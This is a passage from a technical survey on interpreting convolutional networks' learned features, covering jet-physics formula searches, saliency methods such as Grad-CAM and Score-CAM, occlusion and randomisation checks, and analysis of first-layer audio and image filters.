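The convolutional network classifies simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions like those at the Large Hadron Collider. From a 32-by-32-cell image of each jet, it has to determine whether the jet came from a W boson or from a single quark or gluon. W boson jets usually contain two clusters of energy, while the others usually contain one. Physicists already had six good formulas for the task. A small neural network that combined them reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.9504, and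 the convolutional network reached 0.9531. The gap is small but larger than the statistical error.

The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random W jet $x$ a higher score than a random background jet $x'$. For two classifiers $u$ and $v$, Faucett and colleagues define the decision ordering of such a pair as

$$\mathrm{DO}(x,x') = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } (u(x)-u(x'))\,(v(x)-v(x')) \ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

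which is 1 when both put the two jets in the same order, rightly or wrongly. The average decision ordering (ADO) is the mean over all pairs of one W jet and one background jet. A value of 1 means identical decisions at every threshold, and 0.5 means no consistent relation. They replace values below 0.5 by 1 − ADO, since anyone can turn a formula's sign around.

Suppose the network gives two W jets scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two background jets 0.7 and 0.2. It scores the W jet higher in three of the four pairs of a W jet and a background jet. A formula that gives the same jets 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 also orders three pairs correctly, so both have an AUC of 0.75. But each gets a different pair wrong, so their orderings match on only two of the four pairs, and the ADO is 0.5.

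ADO needs a small change to work for decision trees. It counts a product of zero as agreement, so a tree that gave every jet the same score would have a perfect ADO. Trees with few leaves give many pairs of jets the same score, and counting each of these ties as half an agreement would fix the problem.

The search works as follows:

1. Collect the pairs that the convolutional network and the current set of formulas order differently.
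2. For every candidate formula, compute its ADO with the convolutional network on those pairs only.
3. Add the best candidate to the set and train a new small network on the enlarged set.
4. Repeat until the decisions are similar enough.

The candidates were 7,545 energy flow polynomials, a family of formulas that combine the energies in a jet with the distances between them. Starting from the six known formulas, the search selected

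$$\sum_{a,b,c,d} p_a^2\,p_b^2\,p_c^2\,p_d^2\,\sqrt{\theta_{ab}\,\theta_{bc}\,\theta_{ac}\,\theta_{ad}},$$

where $p_a$ is the share of the jet's transverse momentum in cell $a$ and $\theta_{ab}$ is the distance between cells $a$ and $b$. The squares give the most energetic cells extra weight. With this seventh formula the AUC rose to 0.9528, which closes the gap to within the statistical error. Faucett and colleagues point out that physicists had overlooked formulas of this type for identifying W bosons.

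The ADO, however, stayed at 0.971, the same as with six formulas. The network and the formulas still order about 2.9% of pairs differently, which is a lot when each orders only about 4.7% of pairs wrongly. These figures imply that the formulas correctly order roughly three in ten of the pairs the network gets wrong, and vice versa. Some of this disagreement may be ordinary variation between training runs. The paper does not report the ADO between two copies of the convolutional network trained from different starting weights, which would show how much agreement to expect. A network with 488 inputs, nearly all of them formulas from the same family, reached 0.978, so at least slightly closer agreement is possible.

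Other formulas also work in place of the seventh. A plain count of the particles in the jet, ranked third, raises the AUC to 0.9525, as does the formula ranked 60th. Faucett and colleagues suggest that the classifier can improve by recognising either W jets or the background better. In a second search, they started from only the jet's mass and transverse momentum, and seven mostly different formulas brought the AUC to 0.9528 and the ADO to 0.974. A match in performance therefore shows that the formulas carry enough information for the task, but not which quantity the network computes.

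The network was still useful for guiding the search. When the search used the true labels instead and concentrated on the pairs that the current formulas ordered wrongly, the AUC never rose above 0.951. This version wasted effort on jets that look so much like the other kind that even an ideal classifier would order them wrongly. Both versions add one formula at a time, so they can miss two formulas that help a lot, but only when used together.

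### What the black box buys

Substitution also puts a price on readability. The gain from an encoder is

$$\text{score with learned features} - \text{score with hand-designed features},$$

ideally with the same kind of decision module on both sides. For the jets it was 0.0027 in AUC before the seventh formula and nothing measurable afterwards. In breast ultrasound the gain was large, at least against the radiomic features that Prinzi and colleagues tried. It always depends on the best hand-designed set that someone has found so far, so a large gain may only mean that nobody has searched hard enough.

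The gain was negative for Spielman and Zwolak (2026), in *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?*. They worked with images of Bose–Einstein condensates, clouds of atoms so cold that they behave as a single wave. Disturbances appear in the images as dark stripes, and the task was to sort them into three types: solitons that cross the whole cloud, partial ones, and vortices. Their readable model was an explainable boosting machine, which computes a score for each class as

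$$F(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

Training builds each $f_i$ from many small trees that use only feature $i$, so $f_i$ can be plotted as a curve. The model may also include a few terms for pairs of features. The inputs were parameters of a curve fitted to the dark stripe, such as its depth, width and asymmetry, measured separately in the top and bottom halves of the cloud.

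| Model | Balanced accuracy, % | Share of vortices found |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting machine | 92.2 | 0.85 |
| Boosting machine, with extra transformed images of vortices | 94.3 | 0.93 |
| Simple CNN, mean of ten runs | 78.3 | 0.62 |
| CNN designed for this kind of image, best run | 87.0 | 0.85 |

The curves are easy to check against the physics. A deep stripe in the top half raises the score for a partial soliton, and its position hardly matters. The top half matters because Spielman and Zwolak had flipped every partial soliton in the bottom half to the top when they prepared the data. A reader who knows this can see its effect in the curve immediately, which would be much harder in a CNN.

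Spielman and Zwolak take the result as evidence that accuracy and explainability need not conflict. The comparison favours the boosting machine more than they acknowledge. The labels for the three types came from an earlier classifier that used the same kind of fitted parameters, so the boosting machine received nearly the same quantities that had defined the labels, while the CNNs had to extract them from pixels. They also did not tune the CNNs. The first test of the boosting machine apparently included only 13 vortices, compared with 27 for the CNNs, so a single vortex changed the boosting machine's balanced accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

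Their other example, which does not depend on such labels, is removing the interference patterns that dust and vibrations leave in the images. This requires an estimate of what the laser light would have looked like without the atoms. The standard method adds up templates from earlier images, and a person can look at each template. A deep network did slightly better after the researchers had tried more than 100 combinations of settings. Spielman and Zwolak consider the improvement negligible for most experiments, but not for those that study tiny fluctuations from pixel to pixel, where the noise can be larger than the signal.

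## Activation maps: where in the input the encoder responds

Correlations, probes and substitutions treat a learned feature as one number per input, so they cannot show which part of the image or signal the number came from. Analysts look for that part with a heat map laid over the input. The term "activation map" is used for two kinds of heat map. A channel's raw activation map shows where one filter responds, whether or not the rest of the network uses the response. A saliency map combines the maps of many channels, weighting each by its estimated effect on a chosen output.

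### Raw maps and their overlays

Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025), in *ChannelExplorer*, give an example in which channels in an early layer respond to grass, fur and edges, and channels in a later layer respond to a dog's head or body. One run of the network produces the raw maps, but they are hard to examine because a layer can have thousands of channels and most tools display three to five of them.

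For the evolved Atari pipelines, raw maps are almost all an analyst needs, because each response depends on so few pixels. Drawing a dot at a kernel's largest response in each frame would show what the kernel responded to. Counting the frames in which the "player" dot is on the opponent would give the error rate that Custode left out.

Deeper networks are harder to read this way. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last convolutional layer typically has maps of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 values for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Software enlarges the map to the size of the image by interpolating between the values, then colours it and makes it half transparent. The smooth contours come from the interpolation, even when they seem to follow an object's outline.

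The receptive field makes the picture even less precise. In VGG-16, a common network with 13 convolutional layers, neighbouring values of the last 14 by 14 map lie 16 pixels apart in the image, but each value can depend on a square 196 pixels wide. A red spot over a dog's ear therefore means that a filter responded to something in a region that may cover three-quarters of the photograph. The pixels near the centre of that region usually have the most influence.

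The colours can also mislead. Most programs scale each map to the range 0 to 1, so a channel whose strongest response is 0.02 appears in the same bright red as one that reaches 20. A legend with the original values solves this.

### From class activation mapping to Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM) applies to networks that average each of their last maps and then compute a weighted sum. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the response of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $N$ the number of positions. The score of class $c$, apart from a constant, is

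$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\right).$$

Swapping the two sums gives the map. The expression in the last bracket is the contribution of position $(i,j)$, and the score is exactly the average of all contributions. The map divides the score among positions in the last layer, not among pixels.

Many networks don't end this way. Grad-CAM replaces the weights $w^c_k$ with average gradients, which measure how much the score would change if the channel's responses changed slightly:

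$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right).$$

The ReLU sets negative values to zero. In a network where CAM applies, every gradient for channel $k$ is $w^c_k/N$, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM up to a constant factor, apart from the ReLU. In any other network, Grad-CAM is an approximation.

The ReLU can remove half of the story. Take two channels with weights of +0.5 and −0.5 and these maps:

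$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\quad 0.5A^1-0.5A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\ \xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\ \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The class score is zero, even though the final map has one bright corner that looks like clear evidence for the class. The score is the average of the four contributions before the ReLU, and the top right corner counts against the class as strongly as the top left counts for it. The three dark cells are dark for different reasons. The top right contains negative evidence, another contains two responses that cancel, and in the third neither channel responded. Plotting the map without the ReLU, in two colours, distinguishes the top right cell from the other two.

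Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, so it can miss features that encode position. Suppose a learned feature measures how far a ball is to the right of the centre by multiplying each response of a ball-detecting channel by its horizontal coordinate, from −1 at the left edge to +1 at the right, and adding up the products. The gradients are these coordinates, which average to zero, so Grad-CAM gives the channel a weight of zero and returns a blank map, even though the feature depends only on that channel. HiResCAM, a later variant, avoids this by multiplying each response by its own gradient before adding up the channels.

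### Score-CAM and Eigen-CAM

Score-CAM keeps the weighted sum and the ReLU but does not use gradients. It enlarges each channel's map, scales it from 0 to 1, and multiplies the input image by it, so that only the parts the channel marks remain visible. It then runs the network on this masked image, and the channel's weight depends on how high the class score is. Prinzi and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding gradients: they can vanish where a function is flat, and channels with large gradient weights sometimes contribute little to the output. Score-CAM needs one run per channel, or 2,048 runs for a ResNet50.

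Eigen-CAM shows the dominant pattern of activity in a layer, without using gradients. It arranges the responses in a matrix $\tilde A$ with one row per position and one column per channel, uses singular value decomposition to find the direction $v_1$ in which the responses are largest overall, and displays $\tilde A v_1$. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) points out that the method cannot give different maps for different classes, because it does not use a class. The dominant pattern often falls on the main object, but an output can depend on a weaker pattern.

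### Maps for an encoder that feeds a tree

None of the gradient methods can start from a decision tree, because a tree's output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An encoder trained without a classifier has no class score to start from either. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* used such encoders, trained to place images of the same class close together, and computed Grad-CAM through an additional linear classifier. In a pipeline with a decision tree, such a map would explain the additional classifier, which may rely on quite different features from the tree.

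The map should instead target one learned feature $z_m$, with $\partial z_m/\partial A^k_{ij}$ in place of the gradient of the class score. The tree then shows which features need a map. In the MsPacman tree that Qian and colleagues fitted, one decision went through conditions on features 13, 7 and 11, so those three need maps for that decision. The other 13 features did not affect it. If both branches below a condition lead to the same action, that condition's feature did not affect the decision either.

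The direction of the comparison also matters. Feature 13 passed because it was above its threshold, so the relevant regions are those that raised it. Feature 11 passed because it stayed below its threshold, so the relevant regions are those that kept it low, but Grad-CAM's ReLU removes them. Feature 7 was 0.00. If a ReLU inside the network produced this value, its gradient is probably zero and the map blank. The analyst can target the value before that ReLU, but the decision may have depended on the absence of a pattern, which often has no particular location in the image.

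The calculation is unnecessary if the embedding consists of the averages of the last maps. Learned feature $m$ is then the average of channel $m$, so its CAM is that channel's raw activation map.

In *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues (2021) trained a separate network for each of seven standard measurements on the ECGs of 8,939 Danish volunteers, and computed Grad-CAM maps for each network's single continuous output. The maps for the QRS duration highlighted the QRS complex. Those for the QT interval highlighted the start of the QRS complex and the end of the T wave, where a cardiologist would place the interval's limits. The maps for the PR interval also highlighted the T wave, which is not part of that interval's definition.

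### Occlusion

Occlusion tests a map of this kind without gradients. The analyst covers a patch of the input at position $u$, runs the encoder on the altered copy $x^{(u)}$, and records

$$O_m(u) = z_m(x) - z_m(x^{(u)}).$$

Moving a patch 32 pixels wide in steps of 16 across a 224-pixel image takes 169 runs. The same runs show whether the tree's decision changed, which a gradient map cannot do. If $z_3$ is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, only patches that lower $z_3$ by at least 0.1 affect the branch.

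Hicks and colleagues replaced one wave at a time with a straight line in ECGs from a separate group of 6,667 people. The last column shows the result of always giving the same answer.

| Output | Intact beat | P wave blanked | QRS complex blanked | T wave blanked | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT interval, mean error in ms | 3.1 | 3.2 | 31.8 | 47.4 | 21.7 |
| PR interval, mean error in ms | 2.7 | 33.0 | 40.6 | 3.8 | 17.6 |
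| T-wave amplitude, mean error in µV | 5.8 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 339.0 | 129.0 |
| Sex, accuracy in % | 88.8 | 87.5 | 62.4 | 79.8 | 51.2 |

The paper gives the same value, 40.6, for the QRS duration, so one of the two may be a copying error. The map for the PR interval marked the T wave, but the T wave matters very little for that measurement. Hicks and colleagues suggest that the network processes the whole beat before it focuses on a smaller part.

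Several errors are larger than those of a constant guess, so blanking must do more than remove information. The network may have correctly measured the blanked T wave as flat, which would give an amplitude error of about 327 µV, the median amplitude in this group. For the intervals, the network probably gave arbitrary answers because the blanked signal was unlike anything in its training data.

What replaces the covered region can therefore decide the result. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, compared a constant colour, random noise and blur. They used gradients to search for the smallest region whose removal lowers a class score, and found that the search lowered the score by creating artefacts. In one photograph, the mask drew sharp, unnatural edges in the sky instead of deleting a pole. Constant colours and noise caused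 such artefacts more easily than blur.

Unlike a sliding patch, their search can remove several regions at once. If an encoder can recognise an animal from either eye alone, covering one eye changes nothing, so a patch too small to cover both would wrongly suggest that the eyes do not matter.

One of these masks exposed a cue that nobody had intended the network to use. For a photograph of the class "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi expected the mask to cover the jar of sauce, but it covered the spoon. They edited the image by hand and confirmed that obscuring the spoon lowered the score more than obscuring the jar. Their explanation is that the training images for this class contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the images they looked at. The edit makes this case convincing, because a highlighted region doesn't always support the class. In another photograph, a different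 method had highlighted the rear bumper of a truck, but blurring the bumper raised the score for "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

### Conflicting maps of breast lesions

Prinzi and colleagues got conflicting results from Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Eigen-CAM on breast ultrasound. They present ResNet50's maps of four lesions, two of which the network classified correctly. All three maps differ for one lesion, and Grad-CAM's map differs strongly from the other two for the remaining three lesions. In both correctly classified cases, some of the maps centre on the background instead of the lesion. They conclude that such maps are unreliable.

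Four images judged by eye are weak evidence, and some of the disagreement is expected from the formulas. Eigen-CAM shows the dominant activity in the layer, while Grad-CAM shows estimated support for one class, so both maps can be correct and still look different. The disagreement between Grad-CAM and Score-CAM is more worrying because both are meant to show support for one class.

The maps that highlight the background are also ambiguous. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of X-ray images in which every tumour case has a small cross at the bottom. A network would learn to detect the cross, and a doctor would reject a map centred on it, even though the map would correctly show what the network uses. The ultrasound network could have learned from the tissue around a lesion, where a shadow can indicate malignancy, or from the black border around small lesions.

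The maps' low resolution may be a simpler explanation. The network received patches of 128 by 128 pixels, for which the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet50 produces maps of only 4 by 4 values. Each value has a receptive field larger than the whole patch. If the maps came from this layer, as is usual, a bright area beside the lesion is hardly evidence that the network responded to that area. Covering the lesion and then the background, and comparing the changes in the output, would have helped to show where the response came from.

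### Randomisation checks

A map that looks right may not depend on the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by removing what a network had learned and checking whether the maps changed. For the parameter randomisation test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first. For the data randomisation test, they trained a second network on images with shuffled labels.

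Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative ones on the way back, failed. Its maps barely changed as the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also failed. In the parameter test on photographs, Grad-CAM scored similarly to the failed methods on one measure of image similarity, SSIM.

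The clearest case of false reassurance came from the network trained on shuffled labels, which had memorised more than 95% of its training labels but performed at chance on new images. For a handwritten 0, two popular methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, still produced maps that plainly showed the digit. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, and the background pixels are zero, so almost nothing but the digit can appear. An analyst using these maps to check that the network "looks at the digit" would have approved a network that had learned nothing useful about digits.

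Yona and Greenfeld (2021) dispute what a failure means in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They argue that the digit is the only object in such an image, so trained and random networks may both respond to it, and a good method would then give similar maps for both. They designed tasks in which the correct map for the trained network differs from the one a random network should produce. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In the examples they show, Guided Backpropagation marked the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one. This test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backpropagation.

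In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) question whether passing the randomisation test shows that a map is faithful. Two maps of pure noise have almost nothing in common, so a method that produces noise scores very well. They also observe that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map must leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. When they covered regions in order of importance, Guided Backpropagation identified the influential regions better than plain gradients did, the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation test.

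These objections make the check a poor way to rank methods, but a map still fails if it stays the same when the whole encoder is randomised on a task where the map should change. Researchers still use the check as a minimum requirement. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a network for recognising plant diseases, reports that its Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform when the last stages were randomised. This rules out the possibility that the maps merely traced edges in the image, but it doesn't show that the original maps marked the right part of the leaf.

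### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows exactly what a network uses in a real photograph, so it is hard to check directly whether a map marks the right place. Many studies instead delete pixels in order of their importance in the map and measure how quickly the network's confidence falls. A smaller area under the confidence curve indicates a more faithful map. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports areas of 0.081 for Grad-CAM, 0.110 for Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradients differently, and 0.211 for random deletion. The Grad-CAM++ maps looked sharper and fitted the fingers more tightly, but they were less faithful than the Grad-CAM maps by this measure.

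The same study measured the average drop in confidence when only the highlighted region remains visible. A map that highlights the entire image gets a perfect result on this popular score, since nothing is hidden. Domeniconi and colleagues tested this and other scores on artificial images of a circle, square or triangle on a busy picture-book background. All classes shared the same backgrounds and the networks were about 99% accurate, so the shape must have determined the answer. Across ten attribution methods and four networks, they found the average drop to be the least reliable score, with the weakest correlation with how well a map matched the shape. The shape is an imperfect reference, because a network could recognise a triangle from one corner.

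In another experiment with artificial data, *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) measured the overlap between each map and the true region, defined as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. CAM scored 10.4% and Grad-CAM 30.7%, against 91.4% for the paper's own method, which generates an altered version of the image and compares it with the original. The low scores mostly reflect poorly matched outlines. A square blob centred on a square object but twice as wide and tall has an overlap of only 25%, although it points to the right place. The large gap between CAM and Grad-CAM is odd because their formulas are nearly the same, and it may come from a difference in networks or layers.

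*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes a larger comparison of 13 methods on eight networks, using object outlines in 1,000 photographs as the reference for location. An outline shows where the object is, but the network may rely on other parts of the image, so a map that correctly marked the spoon in the chocolate sauce photograph would lose points.

The most troubling results come from *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026). They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs and controlled what the networks could learn by placing a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The networks trained on the 80/20 split used the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

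Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to test images with and without the watermark. Whether the watermark was present explained more than 45% of the variance in the importance assigned to its area, while the training condition explained at most 3%. The maps highlighted the watermark even for networks that had never seen one in training, much as a simple edge filter would. This casts doubt on the well-known finding, made with one of these methods, that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. The classifier may well have relied on the watermark, but the map would probably have looked similar if it had not.

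The result does not cover Grad-CAM, which was not among the five methods. The watermark also did disturb the networks trained without it, whose area under the curve fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the images where dogs usually had the watermark. Giving the watermark some importance was therefore correct in the sense that it affected the output, but most readers would take "important" to mean that the networks had learned to use it as a sign of the class, which these networks had not.

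### Why a location is not a meaning

Even a correct map doesn't show what a learned feature measures. If the map always lights up along the edge of a lesion, the feature could measure the edge's sharpness, irregularity, brightness, or length, since all four have the same location.

Hicks and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained a network to tell men from women by a single averaged heartbeat, which cardiologists can hardly do. The network was right in 89% of cases. The maps highlighted the QRS complex, especially the falling side of its main spike. The researchers then gave a logistic regression the duration of the complex and the heights and timing of its waves, from which the slope can be calculated. The regression was right in 73% of cases, compared with 69% when it used the duration alone. They present the slope as a new insight into the difference between the sexes, and it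 may be part of one. But most of the network's advantage over the duration alone remains unexplained, even though the maps had shown where to look. The maps may also have been incomplete, since blanking the T wave raised the error rate from 11% to 20%, an effect the researchers call minor.

Spectrograms make both questions harder. In a photograph, a viewer can usually name the thing under the red spot, but few people can recognise a sound from a patch of its spectrogram. A single sound is also spread across frequencies. A violin playing a note at 440 hertz produces further tones at 880, 1,320 and higher multiples, and a drum hit covers almost the whole frequency range. One bright patch may therefore contain parts of the violin, the drum and everything else sounding at that moment. Vertical position matters too, because the same shape higher up represents a different pitch.

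Covering part of a spectrogram with zeros may add a burst of noise where the analyst meant to put silence, because zero on a decibel scale is a reference level and can be very loud. Filling the patch with the recording's quietest level is safer, but leaves hard edges that few real sounds have. Turning the highlighted region back into audio and listening to it helps, although the software has to estimate the phase of the waves, which a spectrogram of sound levels lacks. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) assigns importance to wavelet coefficients, each of which stands for a range of frequencies at a certain position. Its maps lost their resemblance to the originals as the network's weights were randomized, so they depend on the network. A listener would still have to work out which property of the sound in a highlighted range the network had measured.

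## Reading the filters of the first layer

An activation map shows where a filter responds, but not what it measures there. In the first layer, an analyst can often work out what a filter measures from its weights, because they act directly on the pixels or sound samples.

### Drawing image filters

To draw an image filter, the analyst turns each weight into one pixel, with mid-grey for zero, lighter shades for positive weights and darker ones for negative weights. Each kernel of the evolved Atari pipelines would give a 5-by-5-pixel picture. All three colour planes need the same scale, because stretching each one separately adds tints that aren't in the weights. A filter that is light on the left and dark on the right responds most strongly to a bright area to the left of a dark one. Printing the sum of the weights also helps, because it equals the filter's response to a uniform patch of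 brightness 1. If the sum is zero, the filter ignores overall brightness.

In trained image networks, first-layer filters often look like a few parallel stripes that fade towards the edges. A Gabor function describes this shape:

$$G(u,v) = A\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{u'^2}{2\sigma_1^2}-\frac{v'^2}{2\sigma_2^2}\right)\cos(2\pi F u' + \psi).$$

Here $u'$ and $v'$ are the pixel coordinates after moving the origin to the centre of the pattern and rotating the axes by an angle $\theta$. A least-squares fit estimates eight numbers: the strength $A$, two coordinates for the centre, the angle, two widths, the stripe frequency $F$ and the phase $\psi$. The search can easily stop at a poor local minimum, so the analyst repeats it from many starting values and keeps the best fit. The analyst then reports how much of the variance in the weights that fit explains. The fitted values give a description such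 as "stripes 6 pixels apart, tilted by 45 degrees".

A good fit means little for small filters. A 3 by 3 filter on a greyscale image has nine weights, and a function with eight parameters can closely fit most sets of nine values, including random ones. Fitting the same function to an untrained network's filters shows how much of the agreement comes from this flexibility.

### The frequency response of a waveform filter

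A picture of a waveform filter is a wiggly line that few people can interpret. Its frequency response is more useful. For a filter with weights $w_0,\dots,w_{W-1}$ and a signal with $f_s$ samples per second, it is

$$H(f) = \sum_{t=0}^{W-1} w_t\, e^{-2\pi i f t/f_s},$$

and $|H(f)|$ is the factor by which the filter multiplies the amplitude of a pure tone of frequency $f$. For the filter (−1, +1), which detects steps, this gives $2\,|\sin(\pi f/f_s)|$. The factor is 0 for a constant signal and rises to 2 at the highest frequency the recording can contain, so a step detector is also a crude high-pass filter. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) recommends this transform for convolutional networks that process brain signals.

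A filter $W$ samples long, at a sampling rate of $f_s$, can't separate frequencies much closer than $f_s/W$. With 401 samples at 16,000 per second, the limit is about 40 Hz. The first-layer filters in Ferretti and colleagues' heartbeat network cover 8 samples at 360 per second, which gives 45 Hz. Most of a heartbeat's power lies below that, so the filters would look nearly alike on a frequency plot.

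To compare a set of learned filters with a hand-designed set, the analyst finds the frequency where each filter's response peaks and the cutoff frequencies where it falls 3 decibels below the peak (half the peak power). Learned filters are usually in arbitrary order, so *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR* (2025) sorts them by peak frequency and then by cutoffs before plotting them.

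The usual reference for sound is the mel scale, which imitates human pitch perception. A common formula is

$$m = 2595\,\log_{10}\!\left(1+\frac{f}{700}\right).$$

A mel filter bank spaces its filters evenly in $m$. If they cover 0 to 8,000 Hz, half of them lie below about 1,770 Hz, whereas even spacing in hertz would put half of them below 4,000 Hz. The analyst sorts the learned filters by centre frequency and compares them with the mel filters on a plot. A correlation coefficient is no use here, because both lists rise from low to high. Filters spaced evenly in hertz still have centre frequencies that correlate with the mel ones at about 0.95.

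In *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR*, the first layers of speech recognisers learned band-pass filters similar to a Gammatone bank, a hand-designed set of filters modelled on the ear. *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) uses a design closely related to one of those compared in the first paper, and starts every filter from random weights. If the filters in the first paper also started from random weights, training must have produced their band-pass shapes.

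Sorting the filters by centre frequency can also hide a pattern in their original order. In the paper's own design, neighbouring filters often had similar centre frequencies before sorting, while the order in the other two designs looked random. This is probably because the next layer in the paper's design slides small two-dimensional filters across neighbouring channels, which works better when similar frequencies are side by side.

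### Filters that can only take a readable form

Nothing forces an ordinary filter to have a simple frequency response. Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, found that some filters of a standard convolutional network had noisy responses and others responded to several separate bands. SincNet avoids this by learning only two numbers per filter, a low cutoff $f_1$ and a high cutoff $f_2$. An ideal band-pass filter is the difference between two low-pass filters, and in the time domain this difference is

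$$g[n] = 2f_2\,\mathrm{sinc}(2\pi f_2 n) - 2f_1\,\mathrm{sinc}(2\pi f_1 n), \qquad \mathrm{sinc}(x)=\frac{\sin x}{x},$$

with frequencies as fractions of the sampling rate. The ideal filter is infinitely long, so the program cuts it to 251 samples and multiplies it by a Hamming window, a smooth bump that softens the ends. The network's 80 filters have 160 learned numbers between them instead of 20,080.

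The cutoffs describe the filter only approximately. At 16,000 samples per second, the window alone spreads the response over about 80 Hz. A filter with cutoffs at 130 and 150 Hz therefore passes a band much wider than 20 Hz. The analyst should still plot the actual response.

Ravanelli and Bengio trained SincNet to identify speakers and added up the frequency responses of all its filters. The sum had three main peaks. The researchers matched the first with the pitch of the voice, which averages 133 Hz for men and 234 Hz for women. The second, near 500 Hz, and the third, from 900 to 1,400 Hz, coincide with typical first and second formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish vowels. The standard network's filters also concentrated on low frequencies but had no clear formant peaks.

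SincNet constrains these filters to be band-pass, so they would have that shape even if training had gone wrong. Only their positions can be evidence of learning. The cutoffs started at mel values, and the mel scale is smooth, so training probably produced the three separate peaks. The same plot for the untrained bank would have settled the question, but the paper does not include it. The constraint did not reduce accuracy. SincNet misidentified 0.85% of the test sentences in one collection and 0.96% in another, against 1.65% and 1.00% for the standard network.

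*SincDPNet* (2026) uses the same kind of filters to recognise bathroom activities by sound. Its filters cover low and middle frequencies densely and high ones sparsely, but a mel bank does too, so this pattern alone doesn't show that training moved the filters. The paper also plots how strongly each class of sound activates each filter, which is more informative. Sustained water sounds activate nearly the same filters, and the network's errors follow a similar pattern.

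LEAF, short for "learnable audio frontend", uses one-dimensional Gabor filters instead. Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues (2021), in *LEAF*, define them as

$$\varphi(t) = e^{2\pi i \eta t}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\,e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2},$$

a tone of frequency $\eta$ that swells and fades. The frequency response is a bell curve centred on $\eta$, and a larger $\sigma$ makes it narrower. LEAF then squares the magnitude of the filtered signal, which gives the energy in that band over time, smooths it and compresses its range.

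LEAF's centre frequencies stayed close to their initial mel values after training on AudioSet. The clearest differences were at the ends of the range. The lowest filter, for instance, was centred near 60 Hz instead of 100 Hz. Zeghidour and colleagues take the small changes as a sign that the mel scale is a strong starting point. They also consider the wider range one reason for LEAF's better results on AudioSet.

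Their other results suggest that the filters contribute less. On eight classification tasks, they combined mel filters and LEAF's filters with three kinds of compression. PCEN (per-channel energy normalisation) divides the energy in each band by its recent average before compressing it, and sPCEN is a version that also learns how fast this average changes.

| Compression | Mel filters, mean accuracy in % | LEAF's filters, mean accuracy in % |
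|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 73.9 | 74.6 |
| PCEN | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| sPCEN | 76.0 | 76.9 |

Each figure has a margin of error of 0.7 or 0.8 points. Changing the compression improved accuracy by about two points, and changing the filters improved it by less than one. Schlüter and Gutenbrunner (2022) later built *EfficientLEAF*, which matched LEAF with 3% of the computation. They found that neither version consistently beat fixed mel filters on six tasks.

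A designer can also fix the filters before training. *A Compact xDAWN-Guided Spatio-Temporal Network with Filter-Bank Convolution for P300 Detection* (2026) describes an EEG network with six fixed filters for the conventional frequency bands, from delta (1–4 Hz) to gamma (30–40 Hz), so that every filter keeps its named band. The names are still approximate, because a filter of 48 samples at, say, 128 samples per second has a frequency resolution of 2.7 Hz, almost the width of the delta band.

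### Filters that stay where they started

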